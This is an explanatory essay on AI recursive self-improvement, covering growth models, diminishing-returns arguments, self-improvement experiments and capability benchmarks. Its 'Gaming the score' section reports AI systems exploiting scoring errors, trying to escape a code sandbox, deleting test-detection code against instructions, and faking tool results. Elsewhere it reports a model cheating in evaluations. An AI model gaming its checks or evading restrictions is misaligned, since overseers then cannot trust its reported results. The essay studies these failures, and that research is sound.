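A researcher who spends half of each week writing code can do twice as much of everything else by handing all the coding to an AI. This assumes the AI works infinitely fast. If it is only $s$ times as fast as people, the speed-up is $1/(1-f+f/s)$, where $f$ is the fraction of work time that the handed-over tasks used to take.

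| Fraction of the work automated ($f$) | Speed-up if the AI is infinitely fast | Speed-up if the AI is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.2 |

This formula assumes that every step forward needs the same mix of tasks, none of which can be skipped. It also assumes that people who hand over part of their work to AI are just as productive at the rest, and that the AI doesn't help them with it. The limit is higher if the AI does help, and lower if people have to spend time checking its work.

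By this formula, an AI that far surpasses its makers at 90% of their work can speed up research at most tenfold. An AI that only matches them, but at all of their work, has no such limit, because the company can keep adding copies. So for the loop to run by itself, how many of the tasks an AI can do matters more than how far it surpasses people at them. The limit also rises as more of the work is automated, from tenfold at $f = 0.9$ to a hundredfold at $f = 0.99$. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough.

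Some of the remaining work may be impossible to automate, because any researcher, human or AI, has to run experiments, which use chips. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that a model in which progress depends only on thinking will overstate the case for an explosion if experiments also matter. The model may also understate the case, because it holds the number of chips fixed while companies are buying more.

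One way to include experiments is to combine labour $L$ and computing power $K$ in a formula such as

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $F$ is the effective research effort and $\rho$ says how well one input can replace the other. If $\rho$ is negative, neither can fully replace the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through the case where $\rho$ is −0.2. An unlimited supply of "superintelligent God-like AIs" would then speed up software progress only about 30 times. With the equal shares written above, the exact limit is $2^5$, or 32. Being smarter than the makers is no help once this limit applies, because the shortage is of chips. But the limit depends heavily on $\rho$, which nobody has measured well for AI research. With the same equal shares, it would be about 1,000 at −0.1 and only 4 at −0.5.

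Research also takes time that extra researchers can't eliminate. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines a robot factory that adds huge numbers of engineers. No number of them could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, carry out and test changes over several rounds. The standard models imply that enough engineers could double it that quickly.

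Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. This limit rises as technology for dividing and coordinating the work improves. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely, even if $r$ is above 1.

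AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others have learned. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. If adding copies stops helping, further progress depends on making each one better or more different from the rest, so the quality of the AI's thinking matters again.

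### The length of each round

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps, because a new model can't be used until it is built. Ord argues that this makes singular growth much harder to reach than the usual models imply. The important quantity is the generation time, the time one full round of improvement takes.

Suppose capability starts at 2 and each round adds the square of the current value. The continuous version of this rule has $r = 2$ and reaches infinity in a finite time. In discrete rounds, the values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but the value is still finite after any number of rounds. If each round takes at least a month, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date.

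However much capability each round adds, growth is singular only if the rounds shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If the first round takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them are over within a year. If the second round instead takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. Ord proves that singular growth occurs exactly when the total time is finite and capability rises past every bound. The gains don't have to grow, and adding one unit per round is enough if the rounds shorten quickly enough.

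Yudkowsky's account of the Chicago pile shows how much generation time matters. The pile's multiplication factor was 1.0006, and it needed the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that were delayed to stay above 1. With the same factor but no delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

AI's feedback loops also differ in length. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, finding better ways to train a model takes months, and changing a scaffold takes seconds. The shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes about three months.

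If generation time has a minimum, growth eventually becomes steadier. Suppose AI shortens each round until it reaches a minimum of three months, and each round then improves capability by 30%. Capability would multiply by almost 2.9 every year. This is fast exponential growth, but the doubling time no longer shrinks. Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would speed up while AI takes over the work, then grow at a high steady rate, and finally level off. This does not reassure him, because even a tenfold speedup in research would bring a decade's worth of progress each year.

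### Reasons to expect the gains to fade

Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a series of machines in which the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on. The gains never stop, but they total only about 21%. Returns diminish much faster here than they do when $r$ is just below 1. In the example where $r$ was 0.7, progress slowed, but efficiency still rose a thousandfold in 30 years and would keep rising without limit. "Diminishing returns" can therefore mean either that an AI improves more and more slowly or that it hardly improves at all.

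The computer scientist Edward Felten made a case for slow growth in January 2018 on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. Computer chess had improved linearly for over 30 years, as measured by Elo ratings, while computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially. If designing machines were like chess, Felten argued, the rate of improvement would be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence at time $T$ would grow like $T\log T$, barely faster than a straight line. A system whose intelligence rose from 10 to 1,000,000 would improve itself only six times as fast. Felten found such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design, though he accepted that we can't know for sure.

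Yudkowsky describes an even more pessimistic version, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI that puts $w$ units of work into improving itself gets back only $\log(w)$. If it puts in a million units, it gets back 6 (in base 10), and reinvesting those 6 raises the return to about 6.000003. In such a world, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy would.

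Yudkowsky replies that if each gain in intelligence required exponentially more effort, evolution should have needed far longer for each step towards the human brain. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People have also never been able to use what they learned to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, as an AI could with its hardware and software, so an AI's returns may be higher than those seen in human history. He calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It is some evidence against a sharp fall in returns below the human level, but little evidence about how hard it is to improve a mind beyond that level.

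The chess example also depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent. A 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead about 100 to 1. The same progress is therefore linear in Elo and exponential in odds. To apply the example to machine design, Felten would have to show which scale is right for an AI's skill at research. The labour models avoid this problem by measuring how much work the software can do on given chips, but so have no measure of the work's quality.

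Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow explosively. He starts by arguing that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim and so requires extraordinary evidence. A model from 1960 fitted an explosive growth curve to the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

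Another of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI doesn't solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

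He is right about the problems, but the growth models already account for this through $\beta$. Falling productivity rules out acceleration only if it falls fast enough to cancel the effect of extra researchers, and his example of chips suggests it may not. If chips doubled in capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times. An eighteenfold fall in productivity at a steady rate of progress means research effort rose eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity. Forethought gives the same figure for computing power per dollar, though it expects a lower one if thinking increases but money for equipment does not.

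Thorstad can answer that the past returns will not last. He argues that even one bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and that physical limits are getting close, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom. Those limits are a good reason to expect trouble for the chip loop, but better software doesn't need smaller transistors. Forethought estimates that software improvements alone could have the same effect as a ten-trillion-fold increase in computing power before they reached a limit. This estimate is very uncertain, but a limit far below it would still allow a large explosion.

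His last reason is that exponentially more computing has at best brought linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This argument has the same problem of scale as Felten's example. It also matters less to the parity argument, which requires only that a given amount of computing power support more researchers of the same quality, not that each AI become more intelligent in proportion to its computing power.

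Thorstad also criticises Chalmers for basing the proportionality thesis on Alan Turing, a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. High returns at one point don't show that returns will stay high. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics. Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on the whole course of the process, so measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule one out. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the start of a singularity, but if the pattern continued, capability would never become infinite.

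### Estimates for AI software

Most published estimates define $r$ slightly differently, as the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. This ratio is above 1 exactly when $1+\lambda-\beta$ is, so the threshold is the same, but the values differ. The two examples above, with $r$ of 1.3 and 0.7, have ratios of 1.6 and about 0.73.

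In March 2025, Forethought reported estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, that ranged from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, after adjusting for kinds of progress other than efficiency. Forethought concluded that if AI did all the research, software improvements alone had about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration. Adding better chip technology raised the chance to about 75%, and having robots build the factories too raised it to about 90%. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

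In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill, who work with Epoch AI, tried two ways of measuring research effort. When they counted published papers, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, though with very wide margins of error. The second method used OpenAI's staff and spending on computing since 2022. They assumed software efficiency was growing at 1.1 a year (on a logarithmic scale, so about threefold), computing at 1.3 and staff at 0.85, and gave computing two-thirds of the weight. Effective research effort then grows at about 1.15 a year, and dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

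Neither measure of effort is very good. The one based on papers about language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. The OpenAI figures leave out academic research that the company used. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate. They also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, and they consider the evidence for this weak.

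The assumption about computing power affects the estimates much more than the choice of data does. The estimates so far assume that research effort will grow in step with the number of AI researchers. If progress also depends on experiments and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the researchers less than doubles the effort. Ho and Whitfill calculate that giving computing two-thirds of the weight divides every estimate by three, which brings them all below 1. Their own estimate falls from 0.96 to about 0.32. Davidson and Houlden's would fall from 1.2 to 0.4, which is enough to change the forecast from explosion to gradual slowing.

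The model itself may be wrong. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but here it has to describe increases of many thousandfold. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a forum post, warns that researchers who study AI's effects have relied too much on this one theory. Figures that seem to show ideas getting harder to find also fit another explanation, in which entrepreneurs replace a product that has become too hard to improve with a new one that has more room for improvement. If AI research works that way, researchers who exhaust one approach could restore their productivity by switching to another.

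It's also unclear whether making researchers twice as smart is as good as having twice as many of them. Ho and Whitfill raise this question and find almost no data on it. If intelligence is worth much more than additional researchers, returns could be far higher than the estimates suggest. But returns could be lower if research has to increase intelligence itself, which has probably grown more slowly than efficiency.

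Better estimates will probably require experiments. Ho and Whitfill propose giving groups of researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much each group improves the software. Trammell proposes assigning the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger teams of AI agents and finding the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

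## Experiments in which AI systems improve themselves

Programs that improve themselves have existed since about 1980, and recent ones can run for days without human help. None was as capable overall as the people who built it, so a system can evidently make real improvements to itself without surpassing its makers. The experiments also give some evidence about how capable a system must be to do this, and a little about whether improving it makes it better at further improvement.

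### Eurisko and AlphaGo Zero

Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University, used heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as looking at the extreme cases of any concept that has proved useful. It stored heuristics in the same format as the concepts they applied to, so it could also apply them to one another and produce new heuristics. Each heuristic had a numerical worth that rose when it contributed to a useful discovery, and Eurisko relied more on those with a high worth.

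In 1981, Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of *Traveller*, a game of space battles. The program simulated battles overnight, and in the morning Lenat threw out the poor ideas. Its fleet of slow, heavily armoured ships won, and a new design won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone.

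Eurisko had more trouble evaluating its own heuristics, because no simulator could show which ones were good. One heuristic it invented soon reached almost the highest possible worth rating by searching for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to their lists of contributors.

Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown later explained why this kind of program stops making progress. Lenat's earlier program AM had explored mathematics by making small changes to short pieces of Lisp code, and a small change to a mathematical definition often produces another meaningful definition. Heuristics required much longer code, and a small change usually turned it into nonsense. Lenat got further by designing a new language in which small changes to heuristics made sense, but Eurisko could not have designed that language itself. Eurisko eventually stopped finding much that was new, and Lenat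 concluded that it knew too little about the world.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, began as a neural network with random weights, so at first it played Go at random. For any position, the network estimated how promising each move was and who would win. A search procedure used these estimates to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations per move, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. A better network made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

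Each new version of AlphaGo Zero's network played 400 games against the best version so far, and took over the self-play only if it won more than 55% of them. After three days and 4.9 million self-play games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016.

AlphaGo Zero went from no skill at Go to playing better than its makers and every other human, without general intelligence and without changing its own learning method. But AI design has no test as easy to run and as certain as the result of a game of Go. AlphaGo Zero's rating also rose much less after a steep climb during the first day, as happens when a system's way of improving stays the same.

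### The same loop with stronger and weaker models

The most direct way to look for a starting threshold is to put models of different ability into the same improvement loop. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, did this with a short "improver" program. It asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code, scores them and returns the best one. They then gave the improver its own code to improve:

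$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

Here $I_{t-1}$ is the current improver, which produces the next one, $I_t$. The language model $L$ never changes. The score $\hat{u}$ is the average quality of the solutions an improver produces when it works on other programs.

In the main test, those other programs had to work out a hidden rule. Each string of ten bits had a label that depended on whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions was odd or even. Some of the labels were wrong, and the programs had to predict the labels of new strings.

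The average score rose over successive rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral. Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 improved the score by at least 3%.

The original improver scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%), apparently because GPT-4 wrote more ambitious programs that ran out of time. GPT-3.5's ideas for improvement were generally reasonable and included well-known search methods, but its code was often too simple or wrong. Some of its changes did little harm to a short program but broke the longer improver. GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have failed mainly at implementing ideas rather than proposing them.

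The threshold for starting this loop lay somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 was far below the level of the researchers who built it, and models have improved a lot since. Zelikman and colleagues think a better scaffold and a larger budget might get some weaker models past the threshold.

### A model that edits its own weights

The Self-Taught Optimizer changed only a scaffold, but in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let models change their own weights directly, without any training. They used four versions of the open model Qwen3.5, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights.

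In its session, each model could write short programs to read and change its own weights. It could also run itself up to 20 times, either to compare its answers to practice problems with and without an edit or to read its internal activity. All four models began with the same obvious fault of losing many marks on mathematics problems because they reached the length limit before finishing their answers.

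| Model | Code runs that worked | Tests of its edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 10% | 0 | Made no edit |
| 4B | 88% | 17 | Solved nothing in its tests after editing, and withdrew its edits |
| 9B | 63% | 18 | Fell from 47.5% to 0% on new problems |
| 27B, same length limit | 75% | 5 | Withdrew its edit |
| 27B, shorter length limit | 88% | 15 | Rose from 57.2% to 58.3% on new problems |

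The 27B model found its successful edit by comparing its internal activity on 20 answers it had finished and 20 that had hit the length limit. The activity in the two groups differed along one direction, $u$. The model replaced each of two weight matrices $W$ in an early layer with $W - 0.05uu^{\top}W$, which reduces the matrix's output along $u$ by 5%. It had first tried larger changes in later layers, but dropped them when its tests showed they did harm.

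Fan and colleagues then gave the 27B model eight more sessions, in which their software checked each finished edit on practice problems that the model could not see. The model withdrew in five. In the other three, its edits raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, though the smallest gain could easily be due to chance. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in all 48 layers of a certain type. It cut the share of answers that reached the length limit before they were finished from 33.6% to 26.1%, so the model had probably improved more at finishing its answers than at mathematics.

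The evidence for a threshold between 9B and 27B is weaker than the table suggests. Each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, without the shorter length limit or the extra check. With the same length limit as the smaller models, the 27B model did not improve itself either, though it did not make itself worse.

In a second, fairer comparison, Fan and colleagues overwrote a small part of a copy of each model with random noise, until the copy could solve nothing, and asked the undamaged original to repair it. The 27B model found the damaged matrix and brought its copy back to 33%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. The smaller models left their copies at zero. The 27B model also altered 19 healthy matrices. If it had changed only the damaged one, its copy would have recovered to 55%.

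The models differed most in how they used evidence. The 4B model's tests repeatedly showed that its edited version solved nothing, but it kept adding edits until it had changed 240 parts of itself. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not reveal any harm. Fan and colleagues conclude that size added "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself". The 27B model therefore needed a little research judgement as well as coding skill. The instructions helped by telling every model to study its failures, try changes at several strengths and test them on fresh problems, so the 27B model had to follow a sound method, which is easier than inventing one.

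### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests. They started with a single coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It could rewrite any of its own code but not the model's weights.

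At the start of each cycle, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, partly at random but favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks and proposes a feature that might have helped. It then tries to add the feature by editing its own code, as it would edit any other program.

The resulting agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt 200 in total. Every agent that still works joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

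At the start, for example, the agent could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file. A later agent replaced this with a tool that swaps one piece of text for another and makes no change if the old text appears more than once. Many further improvements came from that agent's descendants.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores roughly matched or exceeded those of the best open agents that people had designed, but were below those of the best commercial ones.

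Two of the successful agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have missed it. A system that keeps many candidates and can return to them has less need to predict which changes will eventually help. This approach requires more computing, and one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Because the weights stayed fixed, the agent could only get better at using abilities that the model already had. The new scaffold also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of tasks with it and 19% with the original one, but the agent could not have produced that model itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a future version rewrite its own training program, which they did not try because training a model takes so much computing. The experiment therefore can't show how far the process would go if each cycle also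 produced a new model.

Other systems do change their weights by training on their own output. Liu and colleagues describe two examples, STaR and Absolute Zero. STaR generates chains of reasoning and trains on a filtered selection of them. Absolute Zero creates its own reasoning tasks and checks the answers by running code. As with AlphaGo Zero, people designed the training methods, and the systems do not redesign them.

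### AlphaEvolve and Google's own training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on programs other than itself, but some of those programs help train the language models it uses. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person gives it instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models then write changes to the program, the evaluator scores each new version, and the best correct versions go back into a database for further changes.

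When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it reported that the system had sped up an important calculation in the training of Gemini, its main language model, by 23%. This reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve used Gemini models, so Gemini had helped to speed up the training of its successors. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

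AlphaEvolve's faster calculation is a lasting but very small improvement to a successor, made by a system with far less general ability than Google's engineers. If a training run takes three months, as Forethought estimates, a 1% saving finishes it about 22 hours early. Google can use that time to train a slightly better Gemini, but the faster calculation does not in itself make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next speedup.

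AlphaEvolve is well suited to making programs faster because speed is easy to score. The evaluator runs the new program, checks that its output is correct and measures the time. For some mathematical problems in the 2025 paper *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, AlphaEvolve similarly writes programs that search for mathematical objects. The evaluator gives each program a fixed time and scores the best object it finds.

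Building a good evaluator can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often noticed what they had left out only when they saw the first results. People who make such corrections are deciding what the research is for and what counts as success. A system that depends on them has therefore not reached the independence threshold, however long it runs unattended between corrections.

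### Eight days of improving a research agent

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to AI research. Their system, AIDE², from the company Weco AI, rewrites the scaffold of a research agent, an agent that tries changes to code to raise a measured score. The first agent was a simplified version of an older Weco product.

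AIDE² gives every new version the same amount of money to spend on a fixed set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and scaffold design. Each version can see one set of scores while it works, but its grade depends on data it never sees. AIDE² keeps a new version only if its grade is the best so far.

In eight days without human help, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial research agent, which its staff had spent two years developing, scored 0.749. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

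Part of such a rise could be luck, because the highest of many noisy grades is usually an overestimate. If 100 equally good agents had grades with a typical random error of 0.01, the highest-graded would appear about 0.025 better than average. Four benchmarks that played no part in choosing the rewrites provide stronger evidence. The final agent equalled or beat the commercial one on all four, including one that involved improving a physics-based weather model, which was unlike anything in the original tasks. However, an agent from about halfway through the run beat the final one on two of the four.

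The changes were sensible engineering. The first agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and included the full history of its attempts in most of its prompts. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, from cautious changes to complete rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also works from a short summary of its history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks and left more of the budget for further attempts.

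The final agent chooses between strategies mainly by a rule that dates from 2002. AIDE² had to find a suitable idea, make it work and recognise that it helped, but it did not need ideas beyond those of human researchers. For scaffolds at least, this somewhat supports Hanson's view that progress consists mostly of many small additions.

### Gaming the score

A system that keeps whatever scores best will also keep changes that exploit a mistake in the scoring. In one test of the Self-Taught Optimizer, a program returned its predictions in a format the researchers had not expected, and their formula gave it an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. Programs that exceeded the limit on calls to the language model also scored higher than programs that stayed within it, so the improver selected them until the researchers enforced the limit.

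The more capable model also tried to bypass a safety restriction more often. Zelikman and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for 10,000 improvements each to a program that ran code in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code can do. GPT-4 tried to get around the sandbox in 0.42% of its improvements and GPT-3.5 in 0.12%. A written warning did not reduce either rate. GPT-4 usually gave efficiency as the reason, and nothing in its plans suggested malice, but even rare behaviour will occur in a loop that runs thousands of times.

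Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in Claude. After a long session, Claude sometimes wrote out a tool's supposed results without having run the tool. The researchers had the software insert special markers whenever Claude really used a tool, so that any markers in Claude's ordinary text would reveal an imitation. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, against its instructions, which left the fault in place but prevented the test from detecting it. Another agent reduced the fault without tampering with the test and scored 1.67 out of 2.

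A system that selected programs only by score would have favored the one that cheated. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when the agents could see it. Even when the code is hidden, someone still has to check why the winning programs scored well.

Srikanth and colleagues checked AIDE² for this problem with a kind of task it had not trained on. The agents had to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips, and could see only how fast each piece ran by itself. The researchers then put the code into complete training programs to see whether the speed-up survived. The first agent gamed the test in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32% and Weco's commercial agent in 39%. The improvement is encouraging because the selection process had never measured this behaviour, but the final agent still gamed the test in nearly a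 third of cases.

The final agent also patched a scoring program in one of its own tests so that it no longer crashed on every case if any one case failed. Srikanth and colleagues regard the patch as a repair, and it does seem to be one. But part of the rise in the agent's grade may have come from better scoring of its work, and an agent that can change its tests in this way might also be able to weaken them.

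Liu and colleagues report that models which correct their own work without reliable information about their errors can fail to improve it or make it worse. A system that works without people therefore still needs the kind of outside check that Zenil and colleagues call for, and the check must be hard for the system to fool.

### Are the improved systems better improvers?

Most of these experiments measure whether a system got better at its tasks. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, goes further in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, where it writes that the system's better performance on coding tasks "means it has also gotten better at improving itself". The research paper calls this link an assumption. The assumption is reasonable because the agent improves itself by writing code, but an agent can get better at coding tasks without getting better at improving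 itself.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with a version in which the original agent made every change. That version's early gains were good but soon tapered off, and the full system overtook it on both sets of tasks. This is the best evidence in these studies that improved agents can be better at making further improvements. It does not show that the gains accelerate, because a system can outperform one with a fixed improver even while its own gains are shrinking.

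Later systems try to address this gap between skill at tasks and skill at improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), chooses which agents to develop by how well their descendants perform, not just by the agents' own scores. Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces their changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits them with gains in several fields, though these are again gains in task performance.

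The Self-Taught Optimizer measures skill at improvement more directly, because it scores an improver by how much it improves other programs. Zelikman and colleagues took an improver that GPT-4 had developed on the hidden-rule task and tried it on five new tasks, where it beat the original improver every time. On a logic problem, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%, but on a problem about assigning facilities to locations it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. They also point out that an improver that is better at improving other programs is not necessarily better at improving itself.

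Fan and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence on the question because no edited model ever edited itself. Each of the eight extra sessions started from the original weights. The model's three submitted edits came in order of increasing accuracy, but any three different results have a one in six chance of coming in that order.

The eight-day run of AIDE² doesn't settle the question either. Weco's commercial agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, did all the rewriting, while the agents it was improving ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The improver therefore stayed the same, so by the stricter tests this was a long series of improvements and not yet recursion. The improvements did not become more frequent. The first two came within six steps, and the other five took another 79.

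Srikanth and colleagues tested recursion separately, in what they call the ignition test. They gave the best agent from the first 50 steps the job of improving a copy of itself. For comparison, they gave the same job to the commercial agent, which was the product of two years of human work. Each agent did three runs of 50 steps. They did about equally well, with an average final grade of 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the commercial agent. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps and the commercial agent in about 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers called the result inconclusive.

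A clear answer would take far more computing. To detect a gain of 1.1 points from a single edit, Fan and colleagues needed 3,920 answers from each version of their model, and the result was only just statistically significant. Detecting a gain half that size would take about four times as many answers. To compare two improvers, researchers have to repeat the whole improvement process many times. The ignition test had three runs with each improver. If the final grades of such runs typically varied by 0.01, it would take about 32 runs with each to show reliably that one improver was better by 0.005.

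## Tests of AI at engineering, invention and research judgement

When a self-improvement loop stalls, the result rarely shows which part of the system was too weak, but other tests measure the parts separately. Designing AI requires making ideas work, thinking of new ones, and judging which are worth pursuing. In 2026 the leading models had these abilities to very different degrees, so a single score could not show how close AI was to each threshold. The models were strong engineers, and in mathematics they solved problems that experts had failed to solve, but they did poorly on the few tests of research judgement.

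Even technical skills don't all improve at the same rate. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee used an Epoch AI index that puts many benchmarks on one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows the same pattern on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields that include chip design, alignment and recursive self-improvement. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank it first overall but call it bad at software engineering.

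### Engineering

OpenAI has an internal set of tests, the RSI index, of the skills an AI would need for recursive self-improvement. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the tasks come from real AI research and include debugging research systems, running machine learning experiments, improving another model, and speeding up training and the small programs that do a model's calculations. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 57.9%.

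So one generation of models was clearly better than the last at the work that produces new models. It's hard to conclude much more, because outsiders can't inspect or rerun an internal test. The score also doesn't show how close the model is to matching OpenAI's own researchers, who might get 95% or 50% on the same tasks in the same time. A model that always succeeded at speeding up code and always failed at improving another model could have the same average as one that was mediocre at both.

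OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol, given a fairly vague request, carried out the post-training of Luna, a smaller model in the same family. Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this job. Sol improved another model, but Luna is weaker than Sol and so is not its successor.

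METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research. It relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend, because its own measurement had become unreliable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. After METR excluded the attempts in which Sol had cheated, it had no data for several informative long tasks. It estimated Sol's time horizon at 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

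A more direct approach is to measure how much faster people work with a better model. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active time to make a model fine-tuning program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. People were still directing the work, and the task suits AI well because running time is an exact score.

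In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed no model in that family at the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement. By November, OpenAI had placed GPT-6.2 Astra at that level.

### Invention when a computer can check the answer

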